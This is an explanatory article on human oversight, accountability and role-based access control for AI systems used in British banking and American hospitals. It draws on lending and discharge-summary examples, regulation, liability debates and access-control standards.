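# Human oversight and authorised access for AI in banking and medicine

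## What is being overseen, and by whom

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Banking and medicine both use AI to help settle questions that matter a great deal to individuals, such as whether a borrower gets a loan or what a family doctor learns about a patient's stay in hospital. Both sectors also assure the public that a person is responsible for each result.

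Most of the AI used in banking and medicine is predictive or generative. Predictive AI uses a large number of past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a borrower will default, that a payment is fraudulent, or that a patient will get worse overnight. Generative AI produces text or images, including letters, clinical notes and summaries. Predictive models tend to err by putting a number too high or too low, while generative models can write a fluent sentence that nothing in the file supports. Many products combine the two.

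### How much AI banks and hospitals use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the latest official survey of AI use in British finance. It is the fourth in a series that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that different firms answered each time and that the survey's scope changed.

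The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites a separate survey from early 2025 that put AI adoption at 21% among firms in finance and real estate, so the 86% figure does not represent all British financial firms. Much of the gap probably comes from which firms answered. The lower figure includes estate agents and similar businesses. Across the economy, large firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so the 86% figure is the better guide for a big bank.

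ASTP (2025), the federal office that oversees health information technology, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Size and money matter here too. Healthcare Dive reports from the same data that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger health system used it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

Generative AI started later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a survey of 2,174 American hospitals, in which 31.5% had generative AI working inside their electronic patient records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. Doctors' accounts suggest that use has since spread. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February 2026, more than 80% said they use AI professionally,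 double the share in 2023. They use it mostly for documentation and summarising.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online to borrow £9,000 for a car. The bank's AI system reads her application and credit file, then returns a score, a recommendation to refuse, and the factors that counted most against her. A language model turns these into a draft refusal letter. A loan officer sees the recommendation and the letter on one screen and can accept them, change them or pass the case to a colleague. If the officer accepts, the bank refuses the loan and sends the letter.

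The company that developed the system and put it on the market is its provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both. Often more than two companies are involved, because the company that sold the lending software may have built it on another company's language model. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of the financial firms surveyed run internal workflows on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build more specific tools. For the British survey, DIGIT puts the share of AI systems that come from third parties at 39% overall and 53% among those that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Firms therefore depend most on outside companies for the systems whose failure would matter most, and 34% of respondents named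 limited transparency into outside systems as a constraint on using them.

Inside the bank, the loan officer is the user, meaning the person who works with the system as part of a job. The officer is also the reviewer, who checks an output before it reaches the customer, unless the bank requires a second person to sign off refusals. Neither the officer nor a second reviewer can tell whether the scoring model works well in general. An independent validator, a specialist who had no part in building or buying the model, assesses this by testing it on thousands of past applications, before launch and at intervals afterwards. A senior manager, perhaps the head of lending, decides whether the bank will use the system and on what terms. The regulator, which is outside the bank, can demand the records and order changes.

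Of these people, only the loan officer (and a second reviewer, if the bank has one) looks at this woman's letter. The validator, the senior manager and the regulator deal with the system as a whole, so they will miss an error specific to her case, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, unless the officer notices it or the woman complains.

### A discharge summary

In a medical example, a 74-year-old man goes home after six days in hospital with pneumonia. During the stay, his doctors stopped his blood-thinning drug because he had started to bleed. An AI system attached to the electronic patient record reads his notes, test results and drug charts and drafts his discharge summary, the document his family doctor uses to learn what happened and what to do next. A ward doctor edits and signs the draft. The family doctor and the patient each get a copy.

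Suppose the draft lists the blood thinner among the medicines to continue. The notes record that the doctors stopped it, but the model used the drug chart from the day of admission, which still shows it. If the ward doctor misses the mistake, the family doctor may renew the prescription in good faith weeks later.

The provider here may be the company that makes the record system, a smaller firm whose product plugs into it, or the hospital itself. ASTP finds all three for predictive models. The hospital is the deployer. The ward doctor is both user and reviewer, though a pharmacist may also check the list of medicines. A clinical safety team acts as the independent validator if it compares a batch of drafts with the underlying records before launch and its members did not develop the tool. The senior manager might be the chief medical officer. Usually one regulator oversees the hospital, another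 the doctor's licence, and a third the software wherever the law counts it as a medical device.

The family doctor is not on that list, yet she relies on the summary more than anyone. She has no access to the AI system, did not see the draft, and may not know that a machine wrote it, so her only assurance is the ward doctor's signature.

### Why these sectors count as high-stakes

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. They single out health care because it directly affects patient safety, and finance because it bears on personal wealth, market stability and fraud. They add that when oversight fails to catch a model's errors, the harm can be serious and irreversible.

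The harm in the hospital case is irreversible if the man bleeds to death. The loan decision can also cause harm that is hard to undo, even though the bank can always reconsider it. The woman must first suspect a mistake, and a letter that confidently states a wrong reason gives her little cause to. By the time anyone finds the error, she may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate or turned down a job she needed the car to reach.

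Licensing also sets these sectors apart from others. A ward doctor personally holds a licence that a professional body can take away. A loan officer usually has no such licence because the bank holds it instead, and in Britain the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives, well above the loan officer in rank, personally responsible. The person who checks the output therefore has far more to lose personally in a hospital than in a bank.

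Supervision was in place before the current AI systems arrived. The UK government lists rules that already apply to a bank's AI, including the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations on managing the risks of models. Firms told the government that they much prefer these rules to a new regime written for AI. Existing supervision covers the banks that deploy AI, but several of the large AI and cloud companies they now depend on are outside direct regulatory oversight. The plan recommends that the authorities use their existing powers over critical suppliers to assess these companies. It also proposes a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors would certify outside AI providers, though each bank would still have to manage the risks of using a certified model.

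### Outputs, decisions and the person in between

An output is what an AI system produces for a case, such as a score, an alert, a draft letter or a proposed diagnosis. A decision settles what will happen to the person concerned, and is made by someone with the authority to do so. The recommendation to refuse and the draft summary are both outputs. The bank makes a decision when it refuses, and the doctor makes one by signing the summary.

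One case can contain several outputs, and one can be wrong even when the others are right. The bank's model may be right that the woman cannot afford the loan, while the letter gives her a reason that played no part in the recommendation. An officer who checks only the recommendation has then approved a false letter.

Suppose the bank automatically refuses every application below a certain score, and no one reviews the refusal before the letter goes out. The refusal is still the bank's decision, because its managers made it for all such applicants when they set the threshold.

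A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, such as a loan officer who must accept every letter. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, such as a manager who watches a daily chart of automatic refusals and can halt them.

This distinction is less clear in practice, sometimes to the deployer's advantage. Suppose the hospital sends each draft summary automatically at midnight unless a doctor has objected. The doctor is on the loop, because nobody has to approve the summaries and on a busy night they go out unread. But the hospital may describe the doctor as in the loop, because a doctor can see every draft beforehand. Or the bank might grant loans automatically and send only the proposed refusals to an officer. A human is then in the loop for refusals but not for approvals, so no single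 label fits the whole system. Each kind of output has to be classified separately, according to whether it can take effect without a person's approval.

Kandikatla and Radeljić use the terms more loosely. Their human in the loop gives real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system's outputs, which could include a doctor who corrects some drafts while others go out unapproved. They call people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives humans in command. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but the stricter definition would place that researcher in the loop. A deployer's statement that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless readers know which definition the deployer is using. Even the strict definition covers only the order of events, so an officer who approves two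 hundred letters with a single click satisfies it.

The British survey gives some idea of where financial firms keep people involved. It asked 105 firms about AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. DIGIT reports that 80% of these firms use agents to support human decisions, 46% have agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap because one firm may run many agents. Agents handle automated communication with customers at 16% of firms, and planned deployments would raise that to 34%, but no more than 9% expect to use agents to approve customer outcomes by next year.

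### Permission, checking and answering

Who may use an AI system, who checks its output, and who is responsible for the result are three separate questions. A bank asked who is responsible for its AI-drafted letters may reply that only trained loan officers can open the tool, but that only explains who may use it.

An organisation controls access by granting a job function certain powers over the system. That function is then an authorised role, and the software blocks everyone else. A person does the checking, whether by comparing one letter with one file or by testing a model on thousands of files. Afterwards, an identified person or body must answer for the decision, which means explaining it to someone entitled to ask and facing consequences for it.

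Any one of these can be in order while another fails. At the bank, everyone who opens the tool may hold the right role and still approve letters without reading them. At the hospital, a locum doctor without a login might borrow a colleague's, check the draft carefully against the notes, and remove the blood thinner from it. The locum had no permission to use the system, however, and the record now names a doctor who never saw the patient. In a third case, access and checking both go well, but the provider updates its model and the new version drops allergies from long records. A conscientious doctor with forty summaries to sign catches most of the omissions. It is hard to decide who is responsible for the rest, even knowing that the doctor was authorised and checked diligently.

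Hospitals are especially likely to treat access, review and accountability as one thing, because the same person often handles all three. The ward doctor has the login, reads the draft and signs it. In a bank, these roles are divided among several people. An administrator grants the officer's access, the officer checks the letter, and the head of lending may have to explain the pattern of refusals to the regulator.

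A written AI policy does not show that anyone checks the systems it covers. Among British firms that completed the full survey, 94% told regulators they have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT notes that only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and around half reported periodic reviews. American hospitals have a similar but smaller gap. ASTP found that most evaluate their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer do so for all or most of their models.

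Three-quarters of those hospitals also said that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. That may be sensible, since a data scientist and a clinician will notice different faults in a model. It is much less help to the man with pneumonia if he wants to know why his summary included an instruction for his doctor to restart a drug that had made him bleed, because the people who evaluated the model never read his summary and the ward doctor who signed it did not choose the model.

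## What it means to answer for a decision made with AI

Accountability for a decision means that an identified person or body must explain it to someone entitled to ask, and faces consequences for it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch political scientist, similarly describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A forum can be a single person or a body such as a court, an ombudsman or a medical licensing board. A bank's claim to be accountable for its AI is therefore incomplete unless the bank says to whom it is accountable.

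### What an account requires

Outsiders must be able to identify the actor that answers for a decision. A bank meets this requirement because the law treats it as a single body, but "the lending team" does not if a woman who was refused a car loan cannot find out who belongs to it.

Answering for a decision also requires someone with the right to ask about it. The woman can complain to the bank and then, if its reply does not satisfy her, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can call for the file and order compensation. The bank could ignore the same questions from a newspaper. The ward doctor who signed the discharge summary answers to several bodies. A court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the doctor's care fell below that of a competent colleague, while the hospital may be more interested in why forty summaries piled up at the end of one shift.

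AI makes decisions harder to explain. A loan officer can say why a recommendation looked sound, but may not know why the model gave so much weight to one missed phone bill. If the bank bought the model, the head of lending may not know either. The bank can use its contract to require the provider to explain individual scores on request. It will have much less bargaining power after a complaint arrives.

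For an actor to be accountable, consequences must be possible but need not be imposed. They range from a reprimand to a fine or the loss of a licence. If a bank publishes a yearly report on its AI that nobody has the power to reject, the report provides useful openness but falls short of accountability. An actor may also have to account for a decision that was right, since the ombudsman can ask a bank to justify a refusal before anyone knows whether it was a mistake.

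### Causing harm, paying for it and taking the blame

Suppose the bank rejected the woman's application because of a debt that belonged to someone else with the same name. A credit reference agency caused the error by mixing up their files. The bank still owes her an explanation because it made the decision.

Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or bear some other penalty. It can exist without anyone giving an account, as when a hospital settles a claim and admits nothing. People may also have to give an account when they aren't liable. For example, a regulator may question a head of lending for weeks about a pattern of refusals that turns out to break no rule. Blame is a moral judgement that anyone can make without hearing the other side. The man with pneumonia may well blame his family doctor, who renewed the prescription in good faith.

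People in hospitals often confuse these ideas. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, separates legal liability from the treating clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to govern its tools, and the vendor's duties on accuracy, updates and transparency. The studies it covers don't define any of the four in enough detail. In one study, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

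Bovens discusses this difficulty as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that a forum cannot tell whose conduct to judge. The forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. British banking combines the first two approaches. Medicine starts with the individual's own conduct and also holds the hospital answerable.

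### Named managers in British banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it hard to hold bank executives to account, because committees had taken the important decisions and no one person was clearly in charge. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, the bank certifies the fitness of certain staff below them, and basic conduct rules cover nearly everyone else, including loan officers.

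Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person manages. The bank sends it to the regulators and keeps it up to date, along with a map that shows how all the statements fit together. These documents are meant to stop a manager from saying after a failure that someone else was responsible.

The duty of responsibility gives the statement its force. A regulator can act against a senior manager if it shows that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator must prove all three, so a breach that occurred while the manager was responsible is not enough on its own.

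Under the FCA's guidance, what counts as "reasonable steps" depends on factors such as what the manager knew or ought to have known, how large and complex the business was, whether the manager delegated to suitable people and supervised them, and how quickly the manager acted on warning signs. A head of lending would have trouble meeting this test if they never asked for error rates, or if they saw complaints double and did nothing, but they are not expected to check individual refusal letters.

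A case from before the current wave of AI suggests how regulators may treat technology that a bank buys in. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and the move left many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main supplier, a company in the same group. A manager who accepts an AI provider's word that a model works is in a similar position.

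The regime has no separate post for AI. The FCA holds that a senior manager's responsibilities include any AI used in the areas they manage. For the refused loan, that would make the head of lending responsible, but the executive in charge of technology may run the platform and the chief risk officer may oversee model testing. Three managers' statements of responsibilities could therefore cover the same scoring system. It is also unclear how well a manager must understand a model before relying on it.

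The House of Commons Treasury Committee took up this point in a January 2026 report that criticised the authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes, including how much assurance the FCA expects them to have. In October the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The following month David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in an Investment Week opinion column that these did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

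A general standard has some advantages. Managers given a detailed list would be tempted to complete it and look no further, and the list would soon be out of date. But a manager who has only the general standard may not learn what was reasonable until an enforcement case, after customers have suffered losses.

### Doctors, hospitals and vendors

A doctor owes each patient the care a competent colleague would give, and this duty covers how the doctor uses advice from AI. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold that the professional remains responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that this is also the practice in most American states, citing Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI. Anderson also describes a "standoff"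 between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

The hospital has its own duties. It usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it chooses and tests the tool, trains the staff and decides how many summaries one doctor must sign in a shift. The provider, which American hospitals usually call the vendor, can limit its liability by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

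The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, wants to divide responsibility differently. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported in early November on an AMA issue brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The brief also targets vendor indemnification clauses, which settle in advance who will cover the cost if a patient sues, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. As Tanner summarises the AMA's underlying principle, accountability should go to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

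The principle only partly helps with the discharge summary, because the provider, the hospital and the ward doctor could each have prevented the harm, and the principle gives no way to rank them. The provider was best placed to discover that its model sometimes relies on the drug chart from the day of admission. The hospital could have found the same fault by comparing a batch of drafts with the records. Only the ward doctor was in a position to notice the error with this particular blood thinner, since the notes recorded the decision to stop it.

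Later in November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and wants hospitals and insurers held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

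Much would depend on the words "as intended". A vendor could require in its instructions that doctors check every line of every draft against the notes. A ward doctor who missed the blood thinner would then have departed from the intended use, and would lose the protection in just the sort of case where doctors want it. A law of this kind would need to define what checking a vendor can reasonably demand. Otherwise, the instructions could have the same effect as the Alabama licence.

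The AMA's members would benefit from the change, and the other parties have interests too. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the Food and Drug Administration to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

### Whom the public holds responsible

Patients tend to want a doctor to be responsible. In focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* reports a Romanian survey that asked who is responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could name more than one party,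 and 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution.

Surveys like these cover responsibility in general. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) described adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the disease. They varied the part AI played and measured how people reacted to the hospital. In their first study, 299 people, nearly all in Britain, read about an event involving AI alone, a human alone, or the two together. Participants rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. The average responsibility rating was 5.80 for AI alone, 5.10 for the combination and 4.67 for the human alone, where higher means more responsible. Ratings for complaining and for taking legal action followed the same order.

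The second study, of 602 people mostly in Britain and the United States, divided collaboration between physicians and AI into three types. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the physician reviews or builds on the AI's output. In interactive collaboration, the physician works the AI's input into an independent assessment.

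| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Human alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

The sequential row matters most for the discharge summary, because a doctor who edits and signs a machine's draft works this way. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those for AI alone. Interactive collaboration lowered responsibility and complaints to about the level for a human alone, though the fall in threatened legal action could be due to chance. A hospital that puts a human in the loop merely to reassure the public may therefore be disappointed, at least if that person only reviews what the machine has already written.

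Participants reacted to imagined events, and people who are actually injured may behave differently. Choi and colleagues also measured reactions only to the hospital, so their results cannot show whether participants would have blamed the doctor more or less.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and its reputation at the human operator's expense.

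One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who normally spent most of a flight monitoring the automation, suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that they made mistakes, but argues that the design of the automation helped cause them by leaving the pilots little practice and then returning control at the hardest moment.

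The argument carries over to AI in hospitals and banks because the reviewer's action is the last one before the harm and the easiest to find. The record shows who signed the summary, but rarely who decided to buy the tool or cut the time for checking. If an inquiry looks only at who signed, it disciplines one doctor and leaves the tool making the same error for other doctors.

Personal liability may also encourage reviewers to defer to AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, concludes that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice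 Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* considers an imaginary cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after her physician accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose. If accepting the advice is safer in court, doctors who doubt it have a reason not to say so.

The reply to Elish is that naming a responsible person gives the firm a reason to fix the system. If nobody in particular is responsible, a bank can blame a wrong refusal on the computer and carry on, whereas an executive who may be fined or lose a career over it has a reason to ask how often the computer is wrong. Some writers extend this argument to the reviewers themselves. In a bachelor's thesis reviewing the literature, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, Jauhiainen (2025) concludes that holding overseers accountable improves how they perform tasks and process information.

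The evidence for extending it that far is mixed. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians to different statements about who was responsible for a diagnosis. The 96 physicians they analysed each diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice on each and could revise their diagnosis if it disagreed. Those told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, against 59.2% in the control group. Those who saw reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed got 71.7% right.

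The study was small, with 24 physicians in each group, and no real patient or licence was at risk. Real penalties might have stronger effects. Still, the results give little support to the idea that telling reviewers they are responsible will by itself make them more accurate. The reply to Elish is more convincing when applied to executives, because they can change the system.

### Four hundred recommendations a day

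Suppose a bank requires one loan officer to clear 400 AI recommendations in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If it takes six minutes to compare a recommendation with the applicant's file, the officer can properly check 70 and must accept the other 330 without doing so. If 12 of the 400 are wrong, an officer who picks the 70 at random and checks them without error would catch about two of the 12.

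One error that gets through is the refusal of a woman's car loan because of another person's debt. When she complains, the bank finds the officer's name beside the refusal. The officer has to answer to the employer and could lose the job, but cannot explain the decision beyond saying that there was a minute to make it and the score looked normal. Nor could the officer have changed the model or the daily target. Elish's description fits this officer, and a sterner warning about personal responsibility would not allow more time for the decision.

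The officer is sometimes at fault. An officer who had an hour to spare but approved the queue without reading it, or who noticed the same false debt ten times and told nobody, had some control and should answer for how they used it.

The head of lending is in a different position, because the target of 400 is a management decision, and so is the choice to let one person's approval stand as the check. If the refusals breach the FCA's rules, the regulator can ask whether the head of lending knew how long officers had for each case, and what he or she did about it. A manager who expects that question has reason to lower the target, pay for a second reviewer or make the provider correct the model. The reply to Elish works here, provided the regulator finds out. It may never notice the ten or so wrong decisions that get through each day unless customers complain or the bank looks for the pattern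 itself.

The bank could also take an easier route to protecting the manager, by making officers tick a box beside every recommendation to confirm that they have read the full file. The manager could then offer 400 signed confirmations a day as evidence of reasonable steps, though 330 of them would be false statements signed by the officer. Whether named responsibility improves the system or merely shifts blame to more junior staff depends a good deal on whether the regulator would accept those confirmations. The dispute over the FCA's guidance therefore matters to people well below the rank of senior manager.

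## How access roles work

At the bank that refused the car loan, one loan officer can open the AI tool, change its draft and send the letter. The bank could instead divide these permissions among several roles. Under role-based access control, permissions attach to roles, and people receive them only by holding a role.

Access roles are older than the AI systems that banks and hospitals now apply them to. The US government's computer security criteria of the 1980s offered civilian organisations discretionary access control, under which a person who can open a file may let other people open it too. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that this approach does not suit many companies and civilian agencies, where the organisation owns the information and its staff only use it. They worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government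 agency, and took many of their examples from banks and hospitals. For instance, a doctor's role includes prescribing medicine, but the doctor cannot pass that power to a nurse. A pharmacist's role includes dispensing drugs but not prescribing them.

Roles also make administration easier. When an underwriter leaves, the bank withdraws one role, which removes every permission attached to it, so nobody has to remember which systems the underwriter could open.

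### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The simplest model in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) has four kinds of element. A user is a person, though the concept can extend to autonomous software, which raises the separate question of what credentials an AI agent should hold. A role is a job function. A permission is approval to do something to particular data or resources, such as read a credit file. A session is a period of use when one user has some or all of their roles active.

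In symbols:

- U, R, P and S are the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions.
- UA ⊆ U × R lists who holds which role, so (u, r) ∈ UA means that user u holds role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R lists what each role carries, so (p, r) ∈ PA means that role r carries permission p.
- user(s) is the one person to whom session s belongs.
- roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s. It can contain only roles that this person holds: roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}.

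A person in session s can take an action that needs permission p only if some role r is active in that session (r ∈ roles(s)) and has that permission ((p, r) ∈ PA). The person must therefore hold the role and have activated it. Someone who is both an analyst and an underwriter, but has logged in only as an analyst, cannot approve a loan until they activate the underwriter role.

The 1992 version allows one active role at a time and sets three rules for carrying out a transaction. The person must have an active role, the organisation must have authorised the person for that role, and the role must include the transaction. These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, so an organisation can add its own limits. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee who holds the supervisor role but can carry out only some of a supervisor's transactions. A cap on the size of loan an underwriter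 may approve is another such limit.

A transaction here means a procedure together with the data it uses. A teller who enters a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may need the same read and write access to the same files, and differ only in the procedure they use. Similarly, an AI drafting tool may write to the same case record whether it edits a refusal letter or approves it, so a general permission to write to case records would allow it to do both.

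NIST's researchers later joined Sandhu to turn the idea into a standard. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes a core that every product must have, plus optional additions. The American National Standards Institute and its information technology committee adopted the proposal in 2004, according to NIST.

The proposal's core requires every conforming product to be able to list the users who hold a role and the roles that a user holds. The ability to list everything a role permits is optional, because many well-accepted systems lacked it. A bank could therefore own a conforming product that can immediately list all its underwriters and still have trouble finding out what an underwriter can do.

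### Least privilege and separation of duties

Under the principle of least privilege, users get only the permissions their jobs require. The bank has to work out what each job involves, identify the smallest set of permissions needed to do it, and withhold the rest. This limits the harm that a stolen password or a curious employee can cause. Sessions also limit harm, because a user with a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it. However, the software cannot determine whether a role is too broad. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a security officer can configure a role-based system in a way that violates least privilege.

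Separation of duties is a rule that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive task. The usual example is a payment, which one employee initiates and another authorises, so that neither can steal money alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues say the aim is to make fraud and major errors impossible unless several people deliberately collude. That is plausible for fraud but too strong for errors, because two honest people can overlook the same false debt.

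Static separation controls which roles a person may hold. The 2001 proposal expresses it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Nobody may hold n or more roles in the set. With n = 2, a person who holds one of the roles can hold none of the others. A purchasing department with four roles might set n = 3, so that an employee can hold at most two of them.

A rule that nobody may hold two conflicting roles is easy to check, because an administrator needs only the list of who holds which role. But it can fail unnoticed. If someone adds the power to approve letters to the analyst role, every analyst can both draft and approve letters, even though nobody holds two roles. Sandhu and colleagues therefore suggest a matching rule for permissions, which allows only one of the conflicting roles to have a given sensitive permission. They note that other writers hardly mention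 this second rule.

Seniority can cause a similar problem. Many systems let a senior role inherit the permissions of the roles below it, which saves work but would give a head of lending the powers of both analyst and underwriter. The 1996 models let the organisation decide whether to allow this overlap. The 2001 proposal prevents it by counting inherited roles as well as directly assigned ones when applying static separation.

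A small lender may find static separation too expensive. If it has three lending staff and one is on holiday, it may need the other two to draft in some cases and approve in others. Dynamic separation allows this by restricting what people do with their roles rather than which roles they hold. In the version Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe, the same employee may initiate some payments and authorise others, but may never authorise one they initiated, so the software has to check the person's identity as well as the role.

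The 2001 proposal instead defines dynamic separation as a rule that no session may have n or more of the conflicting roles active at once. For example, a shop employee who is both cashier and cashier supervisor must drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor, which forces the closure of the cash drawer. The rule works there because the task ends with the session. But a loan application stays open for days, so an employee could draft a refusal as an analyst at ten o'clock, log out, log back in as an underwriter at eleven and approve the draft without breaking the rule.

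Banks prevent this with a four-eyes check, often called maker-checker, which requires a second person to approve what the first has prepared. For each case, the software compares the identity of the person trying to approve the work with that of the person who prepared it, and blocks the approval if they match. This is the 1992 rule applied to letters instead of payments. Roles alone cannot enforce this check, because Sandhu and colleagues leave the control of sequences of steps out of their model and expect organisations to build it on top.

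All of these checks depend on each person having exactly one user identifier. An employee with two accounts could prepare a letter under one and approve it under the other. When the locum doctor borrowed a colleague's login, two people shared one identifier, and the hospital's software could not tell them apart.

### Five roles for one loan

Suppose the bank replaces the loan officer's single role with the five below. It lets underwriters approve or decline loans of up to £7,500 on their own.

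| Role | What it may do | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Open the application and credit file, run the model, edit the draft letter | Approving or sending a letter |
| Underwriter | Read the whole case, return it to the analyst, approve outcomes on loans up to £7,500 and pass on larger ones | Editing the draft, or approving a case that he or she prepared |
| Second approver | Read the whole case, return it, approve outcomes on loans above £7,500 | Editing the draft, or approving a case on which he or she has already acted |
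| Validator | Read the logs, test the model on past cases | Changing or approving anything in a live case |
| Administrator | Grant and withdraw roles | Opening a case, running the model or altering the log |

Underwriters cannot correct even a typing mistake in a letter, because if they could rewrite a letter and then approve it, nobody else would have checked the new wording, at least on loans below £7,500. The drawback is that a case may go back and forth over a single word. A bank might reasonably let underwriters fix spelling and have them return a letter for any change to the reason for the refusal, although software would have difficulty telling the two kinds of edit apart.

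The validator needs broad read access but should have no power over cases. If validators also approved loans, they would be testing a system that included their own judgements, and would have a reason to find it sound. Reading the logs intrudes on privacy, though, because they contain thousands of people's financial details. The principle of least privilege suggests that the bank should remove names from the validator's copy unless a test needs them.

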